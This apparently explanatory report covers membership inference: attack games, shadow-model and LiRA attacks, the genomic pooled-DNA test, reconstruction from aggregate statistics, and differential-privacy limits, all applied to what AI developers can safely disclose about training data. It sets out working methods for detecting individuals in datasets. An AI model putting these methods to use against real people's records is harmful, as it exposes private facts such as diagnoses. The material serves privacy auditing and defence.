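# Membership Inference and Training-Data Disclosure: How Much an AI Developer Can Publish Before Individual Records Can Be Detected

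## What membership inference is and what a developer can disclose

Membership inference is the attempt to tell whether a particular record was in the training set of a machine-learning model. A record is one unit of training data, such as a patient's row in a hospital table, a photograph or a web page. Records that were in the training set are called members, and all others are non-members. The person attempting the inference, called the attacker, usually has the record already and wants to know whether it is a member. Knowing this can reveal private information. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, an attacker who learns that a neighbour's record is a member also learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

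Membership inference also has non-hostile uses. Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, treat it as an auditing tool, because the companies behind leading language models rarely disclose their training data. Regulators, customers and researchers ask developers to explain their models' predictions and describe their data, but anything a developer publishes in response may help an attacker.

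### The membership game

Researchers define membership inference as a game so that they can measure how much an output reveals. *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?* (Azize and Basu, 2024) gives a simple version. The game starts with one fixed record, the target. A referee draws a dataset at random from some population and flips a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the referee replaces a randomly chosen record in the dataset with the target; otherwise the dataset stays as it is. The referee then runs some procedure on the dataset and shows the attacker only the output, such as a table of averages or a trained model, and the attacker guesses how the coin landed. Blind guessing is right half the time, so any consistently higher success rate must come from the output.

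Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021), in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, picture this as two sets of possible worlds, "in" worlds where the model trained on the record and "out" worlds where it did not. The attacker sits in one of them and has to work out which. (Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about the output, works by keeping the two hard to tell apart.)

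An older version of the game, in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017), trains the model first and then flips the coin to decide whether the attacker receives a random member or a fresh record from the population. The target changes every round, so the score is an average over everybody. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of such games, points out that the risk for outliers can be much higher than this average. An attack can be right about 50% of the time across a population and still do well against particular people in it. A claim that membership inference "fails" against a model therefore means little unless the reader knows how the referee picked the records.

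### Why members look different to a trained model

Membership inference can work because training fits a model to particular records. The loss on a record measures how wrong the model's prediction is. For a classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class, so a confident correct answer has a loss near zero. Training lowers the loss on members, but it lowers the loss on non-members only to the extent that the same patterns hold for them. On average, members therefore have lower loss and more confident predictions.

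Ye and colleagues trace membership inference to genetics, where an early attack detected one person's genome in a mixture of many. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, applied it to machine learning. An attacker can see how confident the target model is on a record, but not how confident it would have been without training on that record. So they trained substitutes, which they named shadow models, on similar data. The attacker knows which records each shadow model trained on, and can therefore label its outputs "in" for those records and "out" for others, then train a classifier to tell the two apart. The attacker then applies that classifier to the target's outputs. A shadow model is one kind of reference model, meaning a model similar to the target that helps an attacker estimate how the target would treat a record it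 had not seen.

Shokri and colleagues tried this on models they had built with Google's and Amazon's cloud services, testing equal numbers of members and non-members. One Google model, which sorted shoppers into 100 purchasing styles, was right on 99.9% of its training records but only 65.9% of new ones. Of the records the attack flagged as members, 93.5% were members. When the same shopping data was divided into only two styles, the model was right on 99.9% of its training records and 98.4% of new ones, and only 50.5% of the flagged records were members, about what guessing would give.

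A gap between a model's accuracy on members and its accuracy on new records is the usual sign of overfitting, and Yeom and colleagues proved how this gap relates to membership inference. One crude attack on a classifier flags a record as a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. The share of members it flags therefore equals the model's accuracy on its training data, and the share of non-members equals its accuracy on new data. The difference between those shares, which Yeom and colleagues call the attack's advantage, is exactly this gap in accuracy.

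A crude attack flags a record as a training-set member whenever the model classifies it correctly. Suppose the model classifies every member and 66% of non-members correctly. In an even mix of the two, the attack flags 166 records for every 100 members, so about 60% of its flags are correct. Shokri and colleagues measured the same 60% when they attacked a shopping model with 66% test accuracy that returned only labels.

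Overfitting is sufficient for an attack but not necessary. Yeom and colleagues prove this with a rigged training algorithm, whose models behave almost normally on ordinary inputs but reveal membership to anyone who holds a secret key. Few developers need to worry about such sabotage. However, in the cloud experiments, which involved no sabotage, one of the Amazon models overfitted the shopping data more than the Google model did (its accuracy was 100% on members and 50.4% on new records), yet the attack was less precise on it. Median precision across classes was 84% for the Amazon model and 94% for the Google model. The type of model also mattered. A small gap between a model's accuracy on members and on new records is a good sign, but it doesn't prove that the model is safe.

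### Measuring an attack

Most attacks give each record a score, such as its negative loss, and flag every record above a threshold as a member. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack correctly flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR across all thresholds. It equals the probability that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

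Averages of this kind can make an attack look much more threatening than it is. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from an image classifier. The plain loss attack was right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack should be most reliable, only 48% were members. Some images are easy, so their loss is low whether or not the model trained on them. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack found no members.

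Average accuracy can also understate the privacy risk. Carlini and colleagues imagine an attack that identifies membership perfectly for 0.1% of users and guesses at random for everyone else. Its accuracy is 50.05%, barely better than chance, even though it fully exposes whether those 0.1% were in the training data.

"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" recommends reporting an attack's true-positive rate (TPR) at a fixed, very low false-positive rate (FPR). It also introduces a stronger attack, LiRA (likelihood ratio attack), which corrects for records that are easy to predict even for models that weren't trained on them. The attacker trains many reference models, some with the record and some without it, and checks which group's losses on that record the target model's loss resembles more. At low FPR, LiRA was ten times as powerful as earlier attacks.

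An attacker looking at one flagged record still wants to know something else: is this one really a member? Precision, the share of flagged records that are members, answers that. It depends on prevalence, the share of members among the records that the attacker tests. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, build prevalence into the game by replacing the fair coin with a weighted one. With p for prevalence, the formula is:

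precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Take an attack with a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 1%, and let the attacker test 10,000 records.

| Prevalence | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | about 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 100 of 1,000 | 90 of 9,000 | about 53% |
| 1 in 2 | 500 of 5,000 | 50 of 5,000 | about 91% |

The model and the attack are the same in every row. Only the pool of candidates has changed.

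Which row is realistic depends on what the attacker knows beforehand. Jayaraman and colleagues give the example of an epidemic, where the members are the patients in one hospital and the non-members are the rest of the city, so prevalence is far below one half. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) gives an example that fits the bottom row, in which the attacker knows that someone took part in one of two medical studies and wants to learn which.

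In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) assume a prevalence of 10% and call an attack reliable only if its precision is at least 95%. An attack with a 10% TPR would need an FPR below about 0.06% to pass. LiRA often misses such a standard. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that its precision was often well short of near-perfect when prevalence was 10% or lower and the attacker had to set the threshold from shadow models.

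Some attacks still work when members are rare. Jayaraman and colleagues designed one that flags only records with especially strong signs of membership. With ten non-members for every member, it exceeded 90% precision on shopping data and on news articles. The models trained on these two datasets were both overfitted, which surely made the attack easier.

Low prevalence is an acute problem for language models because any training set is a tiny fraction of the text that someone might test. Baidoo and Diboo (2026) warn in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* that an attack with a high AUC could therefore produce mostly false alarms. Reporting precision alone would not be enough either, since precision depends on prevalence, which varies with the attacker's situation and is often unknown. Readers also need the TPR and FPR to recalculate precision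 for a different pool.

### Two channels of disclosure

The information available to an attacker depends on what the developer lets the model return to queries and what the developer publishes about the model. The usual labels, "black-box" for query access and "white-box" for access to a model's internals, tend to blur these two decisions. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks that exploit explanations, give the example of a service that hides all its model's parameters but returns a gradient with each prediction. The gradient shows how the prediction would shift if each part of the input changed slightly, and it can be nearly as useful as the parameters to someone trying to copy the model.

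A classifier can return only a label, or it can return a probability for every class. Withholding the probabilities weakened the attack by Shokri and colleagues but did not stop it. When they restricted a model of hospital stays from full probabilities to labels only, the attack's precision fell from 77% to 67%. On shopping data, it fell from 87% to 60%.

For language models, the corresponding output is the log-probability of each token, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a word or piece of a word. Many attacks need these numbers, but *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) notes that many proprietary models do not supply them. An attacker who sees only generated text has to find a substitute.

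A model may also return an explanation of why it gave a prediction. Some explanations score the features that mattered most. Counterfactual explanations show a nearby input that would have received a different answer, and others list the training records that most influenced the prediction. Oksuz and colleagues argue that measuring how much an explanation helps an attacker requires comparing the same attacker with and without it while holding everything else fixed, but many studies also change the attack method.

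The second channel covers everything the developer publishes about the model, including documentation, training recipes, datasets, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. This material helps an attacker interpret the model's outputs but doesn't change them. Even error statistics can help. Yeom and colleagues observe that developers often publish a model's standard error on its training data and on the wider population, and an attacker who has both can calculate whether a given error is more typical of a member or a non-member.

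*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) ranks attackers of a language model along this second channel. The weakest has only the target model. A better equipped attacker also has a checkpoint from just before the last stage of training, which was not trained on that stage's data. Another uses the published recipe to train a comparable model. Like Shokri's shadow models, the checkpoint and the retrained model help the attacker estimate what the loss on a record would have been if the target had not been trained on it.

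### Levels of data disclosure

Training data are the most contested thing a developer can publish, and there are many levels of disclosure between publishing nothing and releasing the full dataset. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five of these levels.

| Level | What the developer provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | Facts about the content and construction of the data | The number of training records, or whether they include personal information |
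| 1b. Supply chain information | Facts about how the data reached the developer | When and from whom the developer collected the data, and under what licence |
| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no for a given document | A novelist submits a book and learns whether it is in the dataset |
| 2b. Subset access | Part of the data, or instructions for generating it | Samples from each phase of training, or the prompts behind synthetic text |
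| 2c. Full access | The entire dataset for one or more stages of development | The complete training data of the open language model OLMo 2 |

Full access to training data is rare. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for membership inference, lists OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 as the only open models with complete data for all three stages of training.

With full access, anyone can search the training data, so membership inference is unnecessary. Membership access lets permitted people check whether a particular record is in the data. Shen and colleagues consider it the minimum for a person who wants to find out whether a model's training data included their name and likeness, and they report that no current policy mandates it. For personal information, the laws they examine require no more than descriptions. Granting membership access is awkward because a stranger who holds the person's record could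 learn just as much from a yes or no. The answer is also not always clear-cut, because texts overlap and a short or common passage may appear in many documents.

Membership inference therefore applies only to the other levels. Subset access exposes the samples themselves and gives an attacker data that resemble the rest of the training set, which Shokri and colleagues needed for their shadow models. Descriptions at levels 1a and 1b need not identify any single record, but they can raise prevalence. If a developer names the clinic that supplied the patient records, an attacker can test only that clinic's patients instead of the whole city. The attack in the worked example might then move from the top row of the table towards the bottom one without any change to the model.

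The level of disclosure at which attacks begin to succeed probably varies between records in the same dataset. Azize and Basu show that even a published average reveals more about an unusual record than about a typical one, so a disclosure that is safe for most people in a training set may still expose those whose records are unusual.

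## How many published statistics reveal who is in a dataset

One published average reveals very little about any one person in a dataset because everyone else's data outweigh theirs, but thousands of averages over the same people can reveal a great deal. Geneticists discovered this in 2008, and the arithmetic behind it gives a rough rule for how many statistics a data holder can publish before an attacker can tell who is in the dataset.

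### Detecting one person in pooled DNA

Genome-wide association studies look for genetic variants that are more common in people with a disease than in others. They compare people at SNPs, positions in the genome where people's DNA often differs by a single letter. Each SNP usually has two variants. A person carries two copies of the genome, so the frequency of a given variant within one person is 0, 0.5 or 1. Researchers used to publish each variant's frequency among all their patients, partly to avoid releasing individual data.

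Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that these frequencies can still give members away. Their attacker needs the target's own genetic data, the published frequencies for the patients, and frequencies for a reference population of similar ancestry. At each SNP, the attacker computes:

D = |target − reference| − |target − patients|

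D is positive when the target is closer to the patients than to the reference population. Suppose a variant has a frequency of 0.3 in the population and the target carries two copies, for a personal frequency of 1. The target's presence among 1,000 patients raises their expected frequency by only 0.0007. Chance differences between the patients and the population are more than ten times as large, so a single SNP is useless to the attacker. Over many SNPs, the chance differences tend to cancel out, while the target's small contributions all shift D in the same direction. The attacker therefore averages D over all the SNPs and divides the result by its standard error.

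In simulations, Homer and colleagues found that 10,000 to 50,000 SNPs were enough to detect a person who supplied between 10% and 0.1% of the DNA in a mixture. In laboratory mixtures of real DNA from more than 40 people, they identified every contributor with no false positives, even when each had supplied well under 1% of the DNA. The non-contributors in these tests also served as the reference population, which probably made them easier to tell apart from the contributors. In mixtures of two people, the test wrongly flagged some of the contributors' parents and children.

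### How research funders responded

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of this research, removed files of aggregate statistics from its public databases on 25 August 2008, four days before the paper was published (NIH, 2008). The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, and the Broad Institute in Massachusetts also withdrew such data, according to The Scientist's *NIH reins in genome access*. Researchers could still apply for access. NIH's *Modifications to Genome-Wide Association Studies (GWAS) Data Access* (2008) describes these steps as preemptive. The agency thought outsiders were unlikely to have detailed genetic data on a target, but expected this to change as the technology spread.

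Ten years later, NIH reopened the summary results of most studies. NIH said in *Access to Genomic Summary Results* that it knew of no case in which anyone had matched a person to a study this way, except in research meant to show it was possible. This is only modest reassurance, because a successful attacker has little reason to report the match. NIH kept restrictions for sensitive studies, such as those of isolated populations or stigmatizing traits. The institution that submits a study decides whether it is sensitive, as UC Irvine's *An update to the NIH Policy* (2018) explains. In a draft policy open for public comment until March 2026, NIH (2025) went further and named genomic summary results as an example of data that typically should not need access controls.

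### The inner-product test

A simplified version of the genetic attack shows how its power depends on the number of records and the number of published averages. Suppose a dataset has n records, each with d attributes that are either +1 or −1, such as +1 for a person who smokes and −1 for one who does not. Assume the attributes are independent and each is +1 for exactly half of the population, so its population average is zero. The data holder publishes the dataset's average for each attribute, q₁ to q_d. These averages usually differ slightly from zero because a sample of n people rarely splits exactly in half.

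The attacker has a target's attributes, y₁ to y_d, and computes the inner product of the two lists:

score = y₁q₁ + y₂q₂ + … + y_d q_d

The score is high when the target's attributes tend to have the same signs as the published averages.

For a non-member, each product is as likely to be positive as negative, so the average score is 0. Each published average has a variance of 1/n, and multiplying it by +1 or −1 does not change that. The score is the sum of d products, so its variance is d/n and its standard deviation is the square root of d/n.

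A member's own attributes went into the averages. The member contributed y₁/n to q₁, and multiplying this by y₁ gives 1/n whether y₁ is +1 or −1. The same happens for every attribute, which adds d/n to the score. The other n − 1 records contribute noise, as they do for a non-member. Members therefore score d/n on average, with almost the same standard deviation as non-members. Dividing the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation gives:

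gap = (d/n) / √(d/n) = √(d/n) standard deviations

With 1,000 records and 10,000 published averages, members score 10 on average and non-members score 0. The standard deviation is about 3.2, so the two averages are about 3.2 standard deviations apart. To hold the FPR at 1%, the attacker flags scores above about 7.4, which catches 80% of members. The table shows how the results change as the dataset grows while the number of published averages stays at 10,000.

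| Records (n) | Gap in standard deviations | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | about 80% |
| 10,000 | 1 | about 9% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | about 1.3% |
| 1 billion | 0.003 | about 1.01% |

The attack in the last row is useless because it flags members hardly more often than non-members. The gap would return to 3.2 only if the data holder published ten billion independent averages.

Even the attack in the first row can produce many false alarms. If only one in a hundred candidates is a member, about 45% of the records it flags are members. Raising the threshold until the FPR is 0.1% increases this precision to 84% and still catches about 53% of members.

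Real attributes seldom split a population in half. *A Primer on Private Statistics* (Kamath and Ullman, 2020) therefore subtracts the population average from both the published average and the target's attribute before multiplying, so that non-members again score zero on average. But the attacker now has to know the population averages, which is why Homer and colleagues needed a reference population. Reference models serve the same purpose in attacks on machine learning.

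*Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* (Dwork, Smith and colleagues, 2017) describes a theorem by Sankararaman and colleagues on how large a reference population is sufficient when the published averages are exact. An attacker with about as many reference records as there are records in the dataset can keep both false positives and false negatives low once d, the number of published averages, exceeds a constant multiple of n, the number of records in the dataset. The constant depends on how low the error rates must be.

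### Rounded averages and a less informed attacker

A data holder might hope to stop the attack by rounding the averages or adding noise to them. Dwork, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts*, proved that this can fail even against an attacker who knows very little about the population. Their main theorem has five conditions:

- The n records are independent samples from one population, and the d attributes are independent of one another.
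- The population averages vary smoothly over a wide enough range, as they would if each were a random number between −1 and 1. Neither the data holder nor the attacker knows them.
- The expected value of each published average is within a fixed distance of the population average, whatever the values of the other attributes.
- The attacker has the target's record and one independent reference record from the same population.
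- The number of attributes d is at least a constant times n² log(1/f), where f is the highest FPR the attacker will accept.

The attacker computes the inner product for the target and for the reference record, and flags the target if its inner product is larger by more than a set threshold. Under these conditions, the attack flags a given non-member with probability at most f, and flags at least one member with probability at least 1 − f.

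A guarantee of identifying one member means a true-positive rate of only about 1/n, so the result matters only when f is well below 1/n. But no attack could guarantee much more against every way of producing approximate averages, because a data holder could publish the averages of a small random subset of the records. These would be roughly right for the whole dataset but would reveal nothing about anyone outside the subset.

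Dwork and colleagues prove a much stronger result when the published numbers depend on the data only through the exact averages, as rounded averages or averages with added random noise do. The attack then flags every member with probability at least 1 − f, for the same order of d.

Rounding fails because even an approximate average must change as the data change. In a thought experiment by Dwork and colleagues, everyone in a dataset starts with the value +1 for some attribute, and the records are changed to −1 one at a time. If the published average is always less than one half from the true average, it must start above 0.5 and end below −0.5. The n changes, one per record, therefore lower it by more than 1 in total, or more than 1/n each on average. Most changes may leave a rounded average unchanged, but a few make it jump. With enough attributes, the attacker can detect the combined effect.

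The n² in the theorem arises because an attacker with only one reference record cannot subtract the population averages, which then add noise to the score. The score's standard deviation is roughly √d instead of √(d/n), while a member's advantage is still about d/n. That advantage is therefore about √d/n standard deviations, so d has to reach about n² before the advantage equals one standard deviation.

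More reference records help. In slides titled *Robust Traceability of Trace Amounts*, Dwork and colleagues give a formula for the number of attributes an attacker needs when the published numbers depend only on the exact averages. Leaving constants aside, it is:

d > n + α²n² + n²/m

Here α is the error in the published averages and m is the number of reference records. With 1,000 records in the dataset, an error of 0.1 and 1,000 reference records, the right-hand side is 12,000. With one reference record, it is just over a million. The slides also report simulations with 100 records and 5,000 attributes, in which the data holder rounded every average to a multiple of 0.1. The attack gave a reliable signal once the attacker had more than about 25 reference records.

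The theorem's condition on the population averages rules out cases in which the data holder can publish accurate averages while barely using the data. If everybody knows that an average lies between 0.50 and 0.52, the data holder can publish 0.51 without looking at any records. If an average can only be −0.5 or 0.5, the data holder can publish whichever is closer to the average in the data, and changing one record will almost never change the answer. Outside such cases, data holders who want to publish many averages safely have to add more noise the more averages they publish, as differential privacy does.

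### Reconstructing a secret about everyone

Dinur and Nissim (2003) studied a more ambitious attacker, who already knows who is in the dataset and wants to learn a secret about each person, such as whether they carry a certain gene. The data holder answers questions about what share of the dataset belongs to a given group and carries the gene.

Suppose the data holder answers this question for every possible group, and each answer is within α of the truth. Dwork and colleagues show in their survey that the attacker can then learn the secret for all but a share 4α of the people. The attacker picks any list of carriers that matches every answer to within α. For the group made up of exactly the true carriers, the attacker's list and the true list are both within α of the answer, so the attacker's list misses carriers making up at most 2α of the dataset. By the same reasoning, it wrongly includes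 non-carriers making up at most another 2α. If α is 1%, the attacker is right about at least 96% of the people.

Even a small dataset has an enormous number of possible groups, but the attacker does not need them all. A second result, which appears in the survey in a slightly more general form, shows that a little more than n randomly chosen groups are enough if the errors are small compared with 1/√n. For 10,000 people, 1/√n is one percentage point.

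Errors of about 1/√n can therefore block this kind of reconstruction. They are no larger than the ordinary sampling error in a survey, so the statistics remain useful. But they do not stop membership inference. When the error α is 1/√n, the term α²n² in the slides' formula equals n, so an attacker with a good reference sample still needs only a number of averages proportional to n, as with exact averages.

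### Applying the formula to a training-data summary

The formula fits best when a developer publishes a modest number of averages over a huge corpus. Suppose a developer trained a model on a billion web pages and publishes the share of pages containing each of 50,000 common words. The gap is √(50,000/1,000,000,000), or about 0.007 standard deviations. The developer would not need to add noise to protect a typical page.

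The n in this calculation is the number of records behind each average, so it is smaller when the developer also publishes statistics about a small part of the corpus. If the billion records include 1,000 patients from a named clinic, and the developer publishes 10,000 averages for those patients alone, the gap is 3.2 again. With only 20 averages for the clinic, the gap would be 0.14, and the attack would be nearly useless on typical records.

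Small counts can reveal membership with far fewer statistics. Suppose a table shows one 97-year-old woman from a village, and the attacker knows that only one woman of that age lives there. That count proves she is a member, and a count of zero would prove she is not. The inner-product calculation does not cover such cases because it assumes that every attribute splits the population in half and that no single person can dominate an average.

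Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye (2025), in *DeSIA*, tested how much small sets of counts reveal. They used US Census data to build datasets of at least 454 people and released only one count for every four people, or about 114 counts for the smallest dataset. The counts came from tables such as sex by age within one racial group. The attacker knows the target's attributes and has records of other people from the same census block. The attacker first checks whether the published counts prove that the target is or is not in the dataset. If they do not, the attacker trains a classifier much as Shokri and colleagues did, but on counts from thousands of imitation datasets instead of outputs from shadow models.

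This membership attack had an AUC of 0.85 and caught 10% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. For the same ratio of statistics to people, the inner-product formula predicts a gap of half a standard deviation, an AUC of about 0.64 and a TPR of only 0.5% at the same FPR. The attack probably did better because many census counts cover very few people. If one candidate in ten were a member, the attack's precision at this FPR would be about 92%. However, the attacker had substantial help, with nine times as many records of other people from the block as there were records in the target dataset.

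Mao and colleagues also used the counts to infer a sensitive attribute, whether a person was Hispanic. This differs from membership inference because the attacker already knows that the person is in the dataset. The researchers assigned the attribute at random so that the attacker could not guess it from age or race. The attack had an AUC of 0.75 and a TPR of 14% at an FPR of 0.1%. The AUC fell to 0.67 and the TPR to 6% when the researchers excluded people for whom the counts allowed only one answer. Adding noise to the counts weakened the attack, but the attack still beat guessing at substantial noise levels.

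The formula also fails when attributes are correlated. Suppose the 10,000 attributes in the first worked case are 100 attributes, each repeated 100 times under different names. They carry only as much information as 100 independent attributes, so the gap falls from 3.2 standard deviations to 0.3. An attacker who overlooked the repetition would also set the threshold far too low, flagging about 41% of non-members along with 53% of members.

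But an attacker who understands the correlations can exploit them. Dwork and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues, who used correlations between SNPs to attack genetic studies with relatively few SNPs and reconstructed some of the participants' genetic data. The number of published statistics is therefore not a safe measure of risk when attributes are correlated, because the true risk may be higher or lower than the formula suggests.

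A membership test can also flag a record that is not in the dataset because it resembles one that is. Homer and colleagues' test flagged the parents and children of people in the dataset because they share much of their DNA. A news article could likewise score highly because the corpus contains a near-copy from another website.

The formula does not apply when a developer publishes names instead of averages. A summary that names a public dataset lets anyone search that part of the training data. A list of the websites that the developer copied raises prevalence, just as naming a clinic does. A list of the people in the data would reveal their membership outright, regardless of its length.

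## What differential privacy guarantees against membership inference

The inner-product test is only one attack, and its success depends on assumptions about the data. Differential privacy (DP) limits how well any membership inference attack can work, including attacks nobody has invented yet, by restricting the procedure that produces the output. The procedure must be randomized, and adding or removing any one record must barely change the probability of any output.

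### The definition

Suppose a clinic wants to publish its number of patients. An attacker already knows 1,000 of them and knows that the only other possible patient is the target. An exact count would reveal whether the target is a patient, so the clinic adds a random whole number, positive or negative, to the true count. Each step away from the true count makes a published value less likely by a factor of e, about 2.7. A published count of 1,002 is one step from the truth if the target is a patient and two steps if not, so it is e times as likely if the target is a patient. For any published count, the likelihoods under the two possibilities differ by at most that factor. The count is still useful because it is within two of the truth 93% of the time.

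The general definition has two parameters, epsilon (ε) and delta (δ). A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set E of possible outputs:

P(M(D) is in E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in E) + δ

Epsilon limits the factor by which one record can change a probability, and delta allows a small additional change. Smaller values give stronger protection. The clinic's count has an epsilon of 1 and a delta of zero.

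The probabilities in the definition of differential privacy come only from the procedure's own randomness, as Dong, Roth and Su (2019) explain in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*. The definition makes no assumption about how typical the data are, so it also protects outliers. An exact average published without noise involves no randomness, so it has no useful guarantee, even if it is taken over a billion web pages and is harmless in practice.

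*Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two versions of "differ in one record" that researchers use. Either one dataset has an extra record, or both are the same size and differ in the content of one record. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a procedure with an epsilon of 1 for adding or removing a record may have an epsilon of 2 for replacing one. A reported epsilon is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer states which version it uses.

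### A limit on every attack

Any attack flags the target after some outputs and not after others. Let E be the set of outputs after which it flags the target. The output falls in E with a probability equal to the TPR if the target is a member, and to the FPR if not. The definition then gives:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The outputs after which the attack does not flag the target give a second limit. They occur with probability 1 − FPR if the target is a non-member and 1 − TPR if it is a member. Applying the definition with the two datasets swapped gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ, which rearranges to:

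1 − TPR ≥ e^(−ε) × (1 − δ − FPR)

The left-hand side is the probability of missing a member, so every attack must miss members at least as often as the right-hand side specifies. Both limits apply to each record separately and are no higher for unusual records.

The table shows the highest TPR that these limits allow at an FPR of 1% when delta is zero. The last column gives the precision of an attack with that TPR when one candidate in ten is a member.

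| Epsilon | Highest possible TPR | Precision at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 23% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 45% |
| 4 | 55% | 86% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 92% |

At an epsilon of 8, e^ε is almost 3,000, so the limit on the true positive rate exceeds 100% and has no effect. The limit on missed members still applies, but it only requires the attack to miss about one member in 3,000.

An attacker can sometimes do as well as the formulas allow. The clinic's attacker could flag the target whenever the published count is above 1,000. This rule has a TPR of 73% and an FPR of 27%, a ratio of exactly e.

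Delta should be far below 1/n, where n is the number of records. Kamath and Ullman point out that a procedure can publish a random share δ of the records in full and still satisfy the definition, even with epsilon at zero. With a million records and a delta of 0.001, this procedure would expose 1,000 people. Bun, Ullman and Vadhan (2013), in *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy*, consider a constant epsilon with a delta far below 1/n to be about the most permissive setting that is still meaningful. DP-SGD, the usual algorithm for training neural networks with differential privacy, cannot fail by exposing records outright, according to Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2024) in *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy*.

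### Why a large epsilon proves little

A developer who reports an epsilon of 8 has ruled out very little, because the TPR limit of 99.97% still allows an attack that finds almost every member. The model may leak much less than the limit allows, and an attack may find no members at all.

Real attackers usually know less than differential privacy assumes. *White-box vs Black-box* (2019) describes a continuum between differential privacy, where the attacker knows every other record, and ordinary membership inference, where the attacker has only a general idea of them. If the attacker knew only that the clinic had 1,000 patients, give or take 30, even the exact count would reveal almost nothing about the target.

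Epsilon and delta can also overstate the risk from a particular procedure, because many procedures share the same values and the formulas give the limit for the worst of them. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, analysed an image classifier with an epsilon of 8 and a delta of 0.00001. Based on those values alone, the limit on TPR at an FPR of 10% was above 99.9%. When they accounted for how the training procedure added noise, the limit fell to 61%. That limit still assumes an attacker who knows all the other records, so a realistic attack would probably do worse.

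*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) explains that an attack's measured results give a lower limit on epsilon. If an attack has a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 1%, and delta is negligible, then e^ε must be at least 10, so epsilon is at least 2.3. A failed attack doesn't show that epsilon is small, since a better attack might succeed.

### The odds of membership

The guarantee also limits how much an attacker can learn from one release. The odds of membership are the probability that the target is a member divided by the probability that it is not, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule, an output multiplies these odds by the ratio of its probability with the target's record to its probability without it. When delta is zero, that ratio cannot exceed e^ε:

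odds after the release ≤ e^ε × odds before the release

The odds also cannot fall by more than the same factor. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) gives an equivalent formula that adds epsilon to the logarithm of the odds.

Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, apply this to a company whose services 10% of the population use. With an epsilon of 1.8, an attacker's odds can grow by a factor of about 6. An attacker who knows only that the target belongs to the population starts with odds of 1:9 that the target is a user, and these can rise to at most about 6:9, or 40%. One who starts at 50% can reach 86%. Because the company's delta is 0.00001 rather than zero, Kazan and colleagues state these limits with 95% probability.

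The limit holds however much the attacker knows about the other records, but it can fail if the target's presence is tied to that of other people whose presence the attacker is unsure of. Suppose four siblings always join studies together, and the attacker does not know whether they joined this one. Evidence about any of them is evidence about all four, so the odds that a given sibling joined could grow by a factor of up to e^(4ε). This cannot happen if the attacker already knows every other record, or if each person's presence is independent of everyone else's.

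*On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) compares what an attacker concludes from the output with what the attacker would have concluded if the target's record had been left out. Differential privacy keeps these conclusions close, whatever else the attacker knows. It does not stop people from learning general facts. If a study finds that smoking causes disease, an insurer may raise premiums for all smokers, including those who took no part.

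When delta is above zero, there may be no fixed limit on the odds. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) shows that there is none for Gaussian (normally distributed) noise, because very rare outputs can change the odds enormously. Kazan and colleagues show that delta is not the probability of such a failure. For a procedure with an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in a million, they can guarantee with 99% probability that the odds change by a factor of no more than about e (2.7). To reduce the failure rate to two in a million, they have to allow a factor of e^1.86, or about 6.4.

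These guaranteed failure rates are conservative. In simulations with Gaussian noise, Sørensen and colleagues found that their limits on an attacker's beliefs failed several orders of magnitude less often than the theory allowed.

### Post-processing, composition and group privacy

Anything computed from a differentially private output, without using the private records again, has the same guarantee as that output. This property is called post-processing. If the clinic publishes a noisy count, a journalist can round it, plot it or combine it with public data without weakening the guarantee. An attacker could do the same calculations, so any attack on the journalist's chart is also an attack on the original count and is subject to the same limits.

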